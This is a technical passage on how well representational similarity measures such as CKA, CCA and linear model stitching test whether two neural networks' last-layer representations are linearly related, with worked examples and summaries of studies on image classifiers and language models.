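### A perfect linear relation with a score of 0.20

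Suppose that f′ has 64 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and that f is the same representation with one coordinate multiplied by s. All 64 canonical correlations are 1 for any s other than zero. The CKA is

(s² + 63) / (8 · √(s⁴ + 63)).

Doubling the coordinate lowers the score only to 0.94, but tripling it lowers the score to 0.75, and multiplying it by 10 lowers the score to 0.20. As the scale factor s grows, the score approaches 1/8.

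If the unembeddings shrink to match, the two models also make identical predictions.

The limit is 1/8 because f′ still has equal variance in every coordinate. Stretching one coordinate of f tenfold and a different coordinate of f′ tenfold lowers the score to 262/10,063, or 0.03, although the relation is still exactly linear. In two dimensions, if the coordinates have variances k and 1 in one network and 1 and k in the other, CKA is 2k/(k² + 1), which tends to 0 as k grows.

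*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) arrives at the same formula by copying neurons. The first network has k copies of neuron A and one of neuron B, and the second has one of A and k of B. Each network splits a neuron's outgoing weight equally among its copies, so both compute the same function. A matrix maps one hidden layer exactly onto the other, but their CKA is 0.20 for k = 10 and 0.02 for k = 100. CKA can therefore be arbitrarily close to zero even when a linear fit has no error. Copied neurons violate the diversity condition because they add no new dimensions, but the two-dimensional pair has the same scores without any copies.

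### A score of 0.994 with one shared direction

Now let both networks have one direction with a standard deviation of 10 and 63 with a standard deviation of 1. The large direction is the same in both, and the other 63 are entirely unrelated. The canonical correlations are one 1 and 63 zeros, so the mean CCA is 1/64, or 0.016. But the CKA is

100² / (100² + 63) = 0.994.

The shared direction accounts for 100 of the 163 units of variance, so a linear regression would have an R² of 0.61. Removing that direction from both networks would reduce the CKA to 0.

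A CKA of exactly 1 does imply a linear relation, and Yamins and Nayebi show how much of this guarantee survives just below 1. They prove that a rotation and a uniform scale map one representation onto the other with a mean squared error of at most

√(2r(1 − c)) · √Σλᵢ²,

where c is the CKA, the λᵢ are the variances of the target representation, and r is the rank of the difference between the rescaled tables of inner products, which is at most the sum of the two widths. For the pair above, r is 126 and the bound comes to 126 units of variance out of 163. This is also the actual error of that map, so no better bound is possible for this pair. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the variance with the same λᵢ, the CKA would have to be about 0.9999.

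Even then, the guarantee concerns only the share of variance the map explains. A direction with very little variance could be completely unrelated in the two networks without noticeably changing the error or the CKA.

### Blocks of similar layers

Trained networks can have a misleadingly high CKA for the same reason as the second 64-dimensional pair. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained residual networks of various widths and depths on CIFAR-10 and computed the CKA between all pairs of layers within each network. In the wide and deep networks, a large block of consecutive layers had scores close to 1 with one another. Such blocks also appeared in narrower networks when the training set was smaller, so they seem to depend on a network's capacity relative to its data.

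In every layer of a block, the first principal component explains most of the variance. When one component dominates both representations, the other terms in the spectral formula are negligible, and CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two first components. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from each layer, the blocks nearly disappeared, which showed that the high scores had come from a single direction that the layers shared.

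The layers in these blocks had very low CKA between networks trained from different seeds. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) explains why. Most test images had small values on the first component, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of the images eliminated the blocks in all three runs examined, and in one run leaving out 1 percent was enough.

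A simple example shows how much the score can drop when different images dominate the two networks. Suppose the first component of each network separates a tenth of the images from the rest, and the two networks separate non-overlapping tenths. The correlation between the two components is then −1/9. If these components account for nearly all the variance, the CKA is about 0.01, however well the other components match.

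Such a low score does not show whether the networks are linearly related. The second network might also encode blue backgrounds, but in a direction with little variance, in which case the canonical correlations could be high. Or it might not encode them linearly. CCA on the same layers would distinguish the two cases.

The dominant component does not seem necessary for good predictions. In the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues penalized any layer whose first component explained more than 20 percent of the variance. This removed the blocks without lowering accuracy and made the representations of different runs more similar.

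The theorem does not cover these hidden layers, but the same checks apply to the last layer. One can report the first component's share of the variance, then recompute CKA without this component and without the inputs that have the most extreme values on it.

### Moving points without changing the output

Davari and colleagues worked out in general how CKA responds when some of the points move. Take a centered representation, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs in place, and move all the others by a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the altered representation tends to

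ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/V · √D, with D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

Here m is the average vector of the inputs that stayed in place, and V is the total variance of the original representation. D is the participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions. D equals M if all the variances are equal and is close to 1 if one direction has almost all the variance.

A single outlier among 10,000 inputs can lower the CKA from 1 to less than 0.001. Suppose the representation has 64 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and every input except one of typical length is shifted by the same vector. After centering, this is the same as moving that one input in the opposite direction. As the shift grows, the CKA approaches 8/9,999.

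A finite distance is enough. Typical vectors in this example have length 8. If one of them moves by 1,000 units along one coordinate, CKA falls to about 0.08. Mean CCA falls only to about 0.99, because the other 63 coordinates are unchanged and their canonical correlations are still 1. Moving a single point is not a linear map, so a test of the theorem should detect it, but the result should indicate a failure on one input in one direction rather than near-total dissimilarity.

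A shift of this kind doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. At the last layer, this direction is perpendicular to all the differences between unembeddings, so the diversity condition fails. Davari and colleagues also show that CKA can drop sharply when one class of points moves away from another, even if the same hyperplane still separates them with the same margin.

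They then altered trained networks directly, raising or lowering CKA without substantially changing the networks' behavior. Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that such changes can even set the CKA between several layers to values chosen in advance.

CKA can also stay high when a representation loses important information. Ding and colleagues, cited by Davari and colleagues, found that removing low-variance principal components barely affects CKA, even when doing so makes a probe trained on the representation significantly less accurate.

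### Very large activations in language models

Language models often have a few coordinates with extremely large values, known as massive activations or outlier dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In the middle layers of models with such large values, one or two principal components explain 50 to 90 percent of the variance, while in other models it takes hundreds to explain as much.

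According to *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), the large values occur mainly at the first token of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as periods. The same tokens can therefore dominate in every language model, which raises the CKA between them, whereas in image networks the dominant images varied with the seed, which lowered the CKA between runs.

Suppose one token in 100 is a start token, whose vector is always the same and 100 times as long as a typical one. The direction of that vector then has about 99 times the variance of all other directions combined. Two models with this property have a CKA above 0.999, even if their representations of all other tokens are unrelated.

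Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LastOPD*, found a similar case when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to imitate the larger Qwen3-4B. Before this training, the CKA between middle layers of the two models was as high as 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5 percent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and the larger solved 82.9 percent. A few dimensions with very large values dominated the similarity scores. Masking these dimensions lowered the cosine between projected representations, the similarity measure used in the training objective, from 0.88 to 0.29. With the same dimensions masked, the CKA between the last layers was only 0.38.

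These dimensions may still matter for the models' behavior. When Yang and colleagues excluded them from a training objective that matched only the models' internal states, the smaller model's final MATH-500 score was 5.6 instead of 11.3. A high CKA due to massive dimensions can therefore reflect a real similarity between the models, but it is not evidence about the hundreds of other dimensions.

The theorem concerns the last layer, where the problem is often milder. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* found that outliers in layer outputs diminish in the final layers. Many models also normalize each vector just before the final linear map, which limits how much longer one token's vector can be than another's.

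Still, the last layer may contain outliers too. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found last-layer dimensions with extreme values for most inputs in many language models. These dimensions generally help to predict frequent words through their interaction with the unembeddings. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) cites work by Timkey and van Schijndel on GPT-2's penultimate layer, where a few dimensions with values of up to 3,000 dominate several standard similarity measures. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with a separate channel reserved for output developed the start-token outlier inside that channel.

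Centering the data removes constant coordinates, so a coordinate that equals 3,000 for every token has no effect on CKA. It is therefore better to check each coordinate's variance than its size, and to compute the score with and without start tokens.

### Agreement by chance and its correction

Like the canonical correlations, CKA is too high when there are too few inputs. Its numerator includes the diagonal entries of both tables, which are the squared lengths of the vectors. These are never negative, so their products add up to a positive number even if the two representations are unrelated.

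*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for the CKA that chance alone produces between two sets of independent random data. If both sets have M dimensions and equal variance in every direction, it simplifies to M/(M + n + 1) for n inputs. With 768 dimensions, this is about 0.43 for 1,000 inputs, 0.28 for 2,000 and 0.07 for 10,000. In small samples, chance inflates the mean squared canonical correlation more than CKA; for 1,000 inputs, it would be 0.77.

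If the variances are unequal, the participation ratio D replaces M, and the chance level is roughly D/(D + n). One dominant direction makes D small. In the 64-dimensional example with a single large direction, D is 2.6, so unrelated data would have a CKA of only about 0.003 with 1,000 inputs. For such representations, chance agreement matters much less than the weight of the dominant direction.

The bias is worst when the networks have more neurons than there are inputs. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. By their formula, the expected CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, even though the matrices are independent.

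The correction sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and adjusts the centering accordingly. If K and L are the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on the diagonal, and kᵢ and lᵢ are their row sums, one computes

H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σkᵢ)(Σlᵢ)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2Σkᵢlᵢ/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

Debiased CKA is H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) · H(L, L)). It is close to zero on average for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. In the 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues used the same formula but averaged each H over batches of 256 inputs before dividing, which saves memory. They proved that this average converges to the value for the full dataset.

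Murphy and colleagues also tested the correction on brain scans of people looking at 720 images. They compared the scans with the layers of two image networks, first in the correct order and then with the images shuffled. Uncorrected CKA was nearly as high for the shuffled data as for the correct pairs. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and positive for the correct pairs in early visual areas. A shuffled control takes little effort and works for any similarity measure. For language models, the control should shuffle whole texts rather than single tokens.

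By contrast, CKA computed from a small sample of neurons underestimates the similarity of the full populations, as Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. This mainly affects brain recordings, but it is also a reason not to save memory by keeping only a random subset of a network's coordinates.

Neither debiasing nor more inputs would change the two 64-dimensional examples. Their scores are exact population values, without any sampling error.

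### The case for ignoring only rotations

Kornblith and colleagues chose CKA because it changes under linear maps. They note that stretching a layer's activations and adjusting the next layer's weights can leave the network's output unchanged, but the stretched network would learn differently from then on. In a linear model, gradient descent converges first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If training stops early, or if the data do not determine a unique solution, the result depends on the scale of the inputs. The popularity of batch normalization, which rescales activations, is further evidence that scale matters to training.

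Rotating the inputs of a linear model, however, does not affect how gradient descent proceeds. Rotating the activations of a neural network leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged if the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, such as independent Gaussians. A measure that ignores rotations and uniform scaling therefore ignores only differences that have no effect on training.

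CKA ignores rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, and there is no natural compromise between this and ignoring all invertible linear maps. A measure that also ignored the scale of individual coordinates would ignore every invertible linear map, because each such map is a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each coordinate, followed by another rotation or reflection.

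Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the scale of a direction carries information. When they plotted CIFAR-10 test images on the first two principal components of two networks with different seeds, the plots looked alike. Distances between inputs depend mainly on these large components, and methods such as style transfer use those distances successfully. A linearly invariant measure gives the same score whether two networks share only their largest components or only their smallest.

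Some empirical comparisons favor CKA. It identifies corresponding layers of separately trained networks more reliably than CCA does. Klabunde and colleagues also describe an experiment in which deleting neurons changed the behavior of ImageNet networks, and CKA tracked these changes better than CCA-based measures did.

One result from Kornblith and colleagues suggests that variance can be a good guide to what the outputs determine. They examined the 64-dimensional layer before the output of CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that two networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions, mostly spanned by the largest principal components. With ten classes, the theorem constrains only nine directions. Mean CCA over all 64 would give most of its weight to directions the theorem doesn't constrain, whereas CKA emphasizes those with high variance.

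But variance identifies the relevant directions only when the network's output depends on the directions with the most variance. Projecting the representations onto the span of the unembeddings before applying CCA finds the relevant directions in every case.

The arguments for CKA are persuasive for judging whether two networks would respond similarly to further training, or whether distances between inputs mean the same thing in both. The theorem, however, is about what follows if two networks have equal output probabilities. A low CKA does not contradict it, even if the networks satisfy all its premises.

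### Agreement closer than the theorem requires

CKA is useful once CCA has established a linear relation. If all the canonical correlations are close to 1, a matrix A relates the two representations, and CKA then depends on how A changes the variances. A CKA score near 1 means A is close to a rotation combined with uniform scaling, at least in the directions with the most variance. The theorem does not predict this, so it must have another cause, such as the optimizer, the initialization or the data.

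To judge such a score, one needs to know what CKA to expect from two runs that agree only up to a linear map. Suppose that their representations are exactly linearly related, but that the principal components of one are randomly oriented relative to those of the other. The squared correlation between any two components then averages 1/M, and the spectral formula gives an expected CKA of

√(D · D′) / M,

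where D and D′ are the two participation ratios. If both runs have one direction with a variance of 100 and 63 with a variance of 1, this baseline is 0.04. A measured CKA of 0.9 would be far above it and would mean that the runs share their dominant direction too. If the variances are all equal, however, the baseline is 1, and a high CKA adds nothing to the canonical correlations.

The baseline is also easy to simulate by whitening one representation, rotating it at random, restoring the original variances along the new axes, and computing its CKA with the other representation. The first three steps form an invertible linear map, so they leave the canonical correlations unchanged, and the procedure works even when those correlations are below 1.

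A single direction can raise the CKA score far above the baseline, so it helps to repeat the comparison after removing the first few principal components from both representations. This shows whether the smaller directions also have similar scales across runs.

A good first test would be to compute CKA with and without the leading components on the two Pythia-160M runs that Nelson and colleagues compared. A rigid map fitted these runs almost as well as a general linear map, and the test would show whether that agreement extends beyond a few dominant directions.

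## Linear model stitching as a test

Model stitching connects the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. A simple map between them, usually linear, converts the sender's representations into inputs for the receiver's remaining layers. Only the map is trained, while both networks stay frozen. If the joined model performs as well as the intact receiver, the sender's representation, once mapped, can replace the receiver's.

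At the last layer before the output, the linear identifiability theorem predicts a perfect join. Let the sender have representations f and unembeddings g, and the receiver f′ and g′. If the two networks assign equal probabilities and satisfy the diversity condition, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. Multiplying the sender's representation by A⁻¹ gives f′(x), so the stitched logits are

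(A⁻¹ f(x))·g′(y) = f′(x)·g′(y).

These are the receiver's own logits, so the stitched model gives the same probabilities as both original networks for every input and output. If the output layers have biases, the map also needs a constant vector.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) define the stitching penalty as the lowest loss that any permitted map achieves, minus the loss of the intact receiver. The theorem predicts a penalty of zero. Unlike a canonical correlation, the penalty depends only on what affects the output. Bansal and colleagues give the example of adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a representation, which lowers CKA even though a stitch can discard the extra coordinates.

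### Three ways to find the map

The strictest test computes the map from the two final weight matrices, without running either network. For a pivot output and M others, let L and L′ again be the matrices of unembedding differences in the two models. The inverse of A is then

S = L′⁻ᵀ Lᵀ.

For the chosen outputs, the stitched model's logit differences, L′ᵀ S f(x), equal the sender's, Lᵀ f(x). This holds for any two networks with an invertible L′, so the match alone is not evidence that the networks are related. The evidence comes from the remaining outputs and from whether the stitched model also agrees with the receiver.

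The four-output example with exchanged clusters shows the difference. With unembeddings of length 12, the KL divergence is only 0.00007. The receiver is the model with b and c exchanged. Computing S from a, b and c gives a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). For the input that belongs to a, the stitched logits of a, b and c are 6, −6 and −18, which are spaced the same way as the sender's 12, 0 and −12. But the logit of d is 18, so the stitched model chooses d with near certainty, while both original networks choose a.

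Using all K outputs avoids the arbitrary choice. If G and G′ are the M × K matrices of centered unembeddings, the least-squares map is S = (G′G′ᵀ)⁻¹G′Gᵀ. If the stitched model matches both original networks on new inputs, the pair satisfies both parts of the theorem, because the same matrix relates the representations and its transpose relates the unembeddings. The dissimilarity d_rep from Nielsen and colleagues' 2026 paper tests the same prediction, but its size depends on the scale of the representations. Stitching measures the mismatch as a loss or a KL divergence, which is easier to interpret.

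The second method fits the map by regression, predicting f′(x) from f(x) on one set of inputs. Least squares with a constant term gives the best linear prediction of f′(x), and therefore of every linear function of f′(x), including the receiver's centered logits. The sender's centered logits are a linear function of f(x), and their mean squared distance from the receiver's is d². The stitched logits are therefore within a mean squared distance of d² from the receiver's on the inputs used for the fit. Since the squared logit distance is at least twice the KL divergence, the stitched model's divergence from the receiver is at most d²/2. A regression stitch between networks with nearly equal logits must therefore succeed, given enough data.

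In the four-output example, the regression map has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The stitched model splits the probability for every input evenly between two outputs, so its loss is 0.69, compared with almost zero for either original model. Regression therefore detects the mismatch that the KL divergence missed. But it doesn't use the sender's unembeddings, so a regression stitch can be lossless even if no single A satisfies both parts of the theorem. The test is also uninformative on the data used to fit the map if there are no more inputs than dimensions, as Kornblith and colleagues' result on small samples implies.

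The loosest method trains the map S on the task, so that the stitched model predicts the correct labels as well as possible. At the last layer this is a convex problem, because the logits are linear in S. Poor optimization therefore can't explain a failure there, though it could for a stitch between earlier layers. Even this method fails in the four-output example. The sender's vectors for a and c have the same midpoint as those for b and d, and an affine map preserves midpoints. But the receiver predicts a and c only from vectors whose coordinates have a positive sum, and b and d only from those with a negative sum. Getting all four inputs right would require the coordinates of the shared midpoint to have both a positive and a negative sum, so no affine map can get more than three right.

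### What a task-trained map can achieve

A failure of the task-trained map is informative, but a success is weak evidence. Moving S to the other side of the inner product shows why:

(S f(x))·g′(y) = f(x)·(Sᵀ g′(y)).

The stitched model is a linear classifier on the sender's representation, with weights Sᵀ g′(y). The receiver only restricts which weights are possible. If there are at most M + 1 outputs and the differences between the receiver's unembeddings are linearly independent, Sᵀ can map those differences to any vectors. The stitched model can then equal any linear classifier on f, so its best possible score depends only on the sender.

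*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves a version of this for squared error. If the output layers and the stitch are linear, and the rows of the receiver's output matrix are linearly independent, the lowest stitching error equals the sender's own lowest error. The rows cannot be linearly independent when there are more outputs than dimensions, as in a language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions. For that model, an unrestricted linear classifier on f would have about 38 million weights, while a stitch has about 590,000. A low loss from a task-trained stitch would therefore be substantial evidence about a language model but no evidence about a ten-class image classifier.

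Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that a trained stitch can also use directions of the sender's representation that do not affect the sender's behavior. The map computed from the unembeddings cannot do this, because it depends on f(x) only through the sender's logits.

Scoring the stitch by accuracy weakens the test further. Without biases, multiplying S by any positive number leaves the most probable output unchanged, so accuracy cannot distinguish the right map from one a hundred times too small. Accuracy can also fail to reveal a nonlinear relation. In the earlier example of representations multiplied by their own squared length, stitching with the identity matrix loses no accuracy. The KL divergence between the stitched model and the receiver would show both kinds of error.

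### Matching class centers

Classifiers often gather the representations of each class into a cluster, and an affine map can line up the clusters of two networks that have little else in common. Let c₀, …, c_{K−1} be the centers (average representations) of K classes in the sender, and c′₀, …, c′_{K−1} those in the receiver. Suppose the sender's centers are in general position, meaning that the K − 1 differences c_k − c₀ are linearly independent. This requires K ≤ M + 1. Then some matrix S sends each c_k − c₀ to c′_k − c′₀, and the affine map x ↦ Sx + c′₀ − Sc₀ sends every center exactly to its counterpart.

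An input of class k whose representation is c_k + e ends up at c′_k + S e. With ten classes in 512 dimensions, the differences between centers span only nine dimensions, and S can be zero in the other 503. The receiver will classify the input correctly as long as the clusters are tight within those nine dimensions, however the inputs within a class are arranged. The argument also holds for any of the 3.6 million ways of pairing ten classes with ten classes, so the classes don't have to correspond. The same counting argument, applied to inputs instead of class centers, shows why linear similarity is meaningless when there are too few inputs.

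If an image classifier has fewer than M + 1 classes, the diversity condition fails and the theorem doesn't apply to the full representation. With exactly M + 1 classes, the theorem can apply, but an affine map can match the centers whether or not the theorem's prediction holds, so only variation within classes can provide evidence. The centers test the theorem only when there are more than M + 1 classes. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 512 dimensions, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 2,048 dimensions. Most stitching experiments on images use networks like these, which have fewer than M + 1 classes even at the last layer.

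Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that a task-trained stitch can reach high accuracy on clustered noise. They drew ten random vectors as class centers, added noise to make 6,000 points per class, and used these points in place of a sender's representations. When the stitch fed them into a network trained on handwritten digits, no accuracy was lost. Clustered noise stitched into an ImageNet classifier just before its final linear layer reached 100 percent accuracy, while the intact network gets 76.13 percent of real images right. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell when they increased the noise around each center, so the score measured how well separated the clusters were.

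They also stitched networks into themselves using labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in the later layers, as expected if stitching can succeed with any pairing of classes. In another experiment, they stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognizes birds by their songs, matching ten image classes to ten bird species. When stitched just before the final layer, the model was right 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 77.98 percent for the birdsong network on its own task.

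Smith and colleagues designed their main experiments to show that stitching cannot distinguish networks that rely on different cues. They trained one network to recognize digits on randomly colored backgrounds and another to recognize the background color while ignoring the digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which each digit always had the same color. At every layer they tried, stitching the color network into the digit network gave higher accuracy than the digit network had alone. Some information about the digits might have leaked through the color network, so they repeated the test with images that had no digits and a receiving network trained on gray digits. Accuracy rose from 99.0 to 100 percent.

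These results do not contradict the theorem, because the networks do not satisfy its premise of equal distributions. A digit network and a color network agree on images where color and digit always match, but their outputs differ on nearly all others. The results do show that two representations can be related in almost any way and still give high accuracy after task training, as long as both separate the classes.

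### Stitching between earlier layers

Most stitching experiments join networks at layers well before the output, where the theorem does not apply. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 and, as Bansal and colleagues recount, found that certain early layers of a network trained to recognize places were compatible with AlexNet, another image classifier. They connected the networks with 1×1 convolutions, which apply the same linear map at every position of an image.

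Bansal and colleagues used such maps to compare pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. They tested several residual networks, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer, training each stitch on the labels. At every layer they joined, the stitched network's error was within about 3 percentage points of the original networks' error. They also stitched ImageNet networks trained without labels, apart from a final linear classifier, into a network trained with labels, and the error rose by at most 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the error rose by at most 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

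As a control, they stitched an untrained network into a trained one. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the map could not solve the task by itself. This control does not exclude the class-center explanation, however, because an untrained network doesn't separate the classes into clusters. Smith and colleagues' clustered noise would be a better control for that explanation.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) also found that networks trained on the same task under different settings could be stitched with little loss. They trained some maps on the true labels or the receiver's output probabilities, which later papers call task loss matching. They fitted others directly to the receiver's representations, which later papers call direct matching. Direct matching is the regression stitch described above.

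A good regression fit guarantees a good stitch at earlier layers too, within limits. Suppose that the receiver's remaining layers never magnify the distance between two vectors by more than a factor κ. Insulla and colleagues prove a bound on the stitched model's squared error that one can write as

√(stitched error) ≤ √(receiver's error) + κ · √(regression error).

With a receiver's error of 0.04, a regression error of 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched error is at most 0.09. With κ = 10, the bound rises to 1.44, so it is of little use for deep networks that can magnify small differences. Whatever the value of κ, a small stitched error doesn't imply a small regression error, because, as the paper points out, two representations can be compatible for a task without being similar.

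Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small residual networks with 10 to 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and stitched all 256 ordered pairs at every combination of residual blocks. A sender's layer stitched well into nearly every layer that came proportionally earlier in the receiver, even when the two were so far apart that few people would expect them to be similar. In effect, the last blocks of one network could feed the first blocks of another. The researchers had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth.

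One explanation is that late layers retain enough information to approximate earlier ones. Another is that a late layer already separates the classes, so the map only has to produce inputs that the receiver classifies correctly, even if they are unlike its usual representations. Hernandez and colleagues tried to test the second explanation by measuring how far the stitched vectors were from the receiver's own. Task-trained maps usually produced vectors farther away than maps fitted by regression did, but the difference was smaller than they had predicted, so they considered the result inconclusive.

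Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found stronger evidence in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and stitched all pairs of blocks. For each layer they studied, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal representations from abnormal ones. In most cases the detector could separate the output of a task-trained stitch from normal representations, often perfectly, even though the stitched network was accurate. Regression stitches that scored well produced normal representations.

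Another test measures how often each method identifies the right layer. Each layer should be most similar to itself within one network, and to the layer at the same position when compared with a second network of the same design. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | ViT-Ti, same network | ResNet-18, two networks | ViT-Ti, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
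| Task-trained stitch, by accuracy | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Regression stitch, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Regression stitch, by fitting error | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Guessing | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The task-trained stitch's failures within a single network are the most damaging. The identity matrix joins a layer to itself perfectly, and Balogh and Jelasity started training from that map. Yet after training, stitching to a different layer often gave higher accuracy than stitching the layer to itself. The comparison between two networks is less relevant to linear identifiability, because neighboring layers may both be almost linear functions of the corresponding layer in the other network. A measure of linear relations should then give both a high score.

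Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, but add that task-trained stitches can still show that two representations are incompatible. They fitted their regression maps on only 100 training images. At a convolutional layer, each image supplies a vector for each of many positions, but at the last layer of a ResNet it supplies only one vector. One hundred vectors are far too few to fit a map in 512 dimensions, so testing the theorem with this method requires a much larger sample.

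### Stitching in both directions

The matrix A in the theorem is invertible, so stitching, like regression, should work in both directions. If the sender represents everything the receiver does plus a second topic, the sender can replace the receiver, but not vice versa.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that the penalty of the best stitch, counted as zero if negative, measures how much information about the label the receiver's representation provides beyond the sender's, counting only information that the permitted maps can extract. Two representations are equivalent only if this quantity is zero in both directions. As a practical score, the paper divides the stitched accuracy by the receiver's accuracy in each direction and takes the lower ratio.

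They tested the idea on 58 image networks, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. Many pairs scored about equally in both directions, but a substantial number were much more compatible one way than the other. They also fitted regression maps in both directions and took the lower R². When the lower R² was close to 1, the accuracy ratio was almost always above 0.95. High accuracy ratios were also common among pairs with a low R², as expected from the class-center argument.

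Stitching scores also depend on the task. Almudévar and Ortega took networks trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared stitches for those classes with stitches for the 20 broader categories that contain them. The broader categories consistently scored higher. A stitch that preserves a language model's probabilities for every token is therefore much better evidence than one that preserves ten class labels.

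Requiring success in both directions excludes one-sided cases, but two networks that rely on different cues can still pass when the stitching map is trained on the task. Smith and colleagues found that the digit network also stitched into the color network at some layers with higher accuracy than the color network had alone, so these two networks would pass a two-way test at those layers. Regression in both directions is stricter because the map has to reproduce the other network's vectors, not just its labels.

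Grant's method builds invertibility into the map. It learns a rotation and a scale factor for each network, which bring the directions that affect behavior into a common space. It then swaps the components along those directions between the networks, both ways, and checks whether their behavior changes as predicted. This gives a stronger guarantee than separate one-way stitches. But A can also stretch and shear, so two networks that satisfy the theorem exactly could fail a test that permits only rotations and uniform scaling.

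### Inputs with the same representation

If f(x) = A f′(x) with an invertible A, two inputs with the same representation in one network also have the same representation in the other. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) test for such shared invariances in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation at the stitching layer nearly equals that of the image. They then train the map on these synthetic inputs, using the receiver's responses to the same inputs as targets, and test it on real images. If the receiver doesn't treat a synthetic input like the image it was matched to, the map learns from the wrong targets and performs badly.

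They stitched four senders into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a network trained from another initialization, one trained largely without labels, and one trained on images with a colored pixel that revealed the class. With ordinary stitching into deep layers, all four appeared highly similar to the receiver. With the synthetic inputs, similarity fell as the senders differed more from the receiver, reaching chance level for the network that relied on the pixel.

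The paper also introduces a training objective, functional latent alignment, which matches the receiver's activations at the stitching layer and at every later layer up to the last one before the output. A stitch at the last layer has no later layers to match, so the objective reduces to fitting the representation directly. Functional latent alignment did not solve the problem on ordinary images. In another experiment, neither network had seen the colored pixels, but the stitches learned to use them under every objective, including this one. Training on the synthetic inputs largely prevented the stitches from doing so.

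If two synthetic inputs have the same last-layer representation in the sender, the sender gives them the same probabilities. If the receiver gives them different probabilities, the two networks must disagree on at least one of the inputs, and the linear identifiability theorem's premise of equal distributions fails for that input. The representations may still be linearly related on ordinary data. A low score in this test can therefore reflect disagreement on inputs that neither network would encounter in normal use.

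### Stitching language models

Language models are better suited to a stitching test than image classifiers because they have far more outputs than dimensions. But recent experiments join models of different sizes at intermediate layers. *KLAS* (2026) connects early blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to later blocks of the 3B model to get models of intermediate size. It chooses the blocks by comparing the next-token predictions that linear probes make from each layer. The resulting models did somewhat better on the question-answering benchmark TruthfulQA than models stitched at positions based on layer count. This result is evidence that the method finds good places to join two models, but does not measure how similar their representations are.

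Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, come closer to a similarity test. They fitted affine maps in both directions at once between a smaller and a larger model from the same family, minimizing the squared error between representations. They paired each layer of the smaller model with the layer of the larger one that had the highest SVCCA score. The table shows the average loss per token on web text.

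| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

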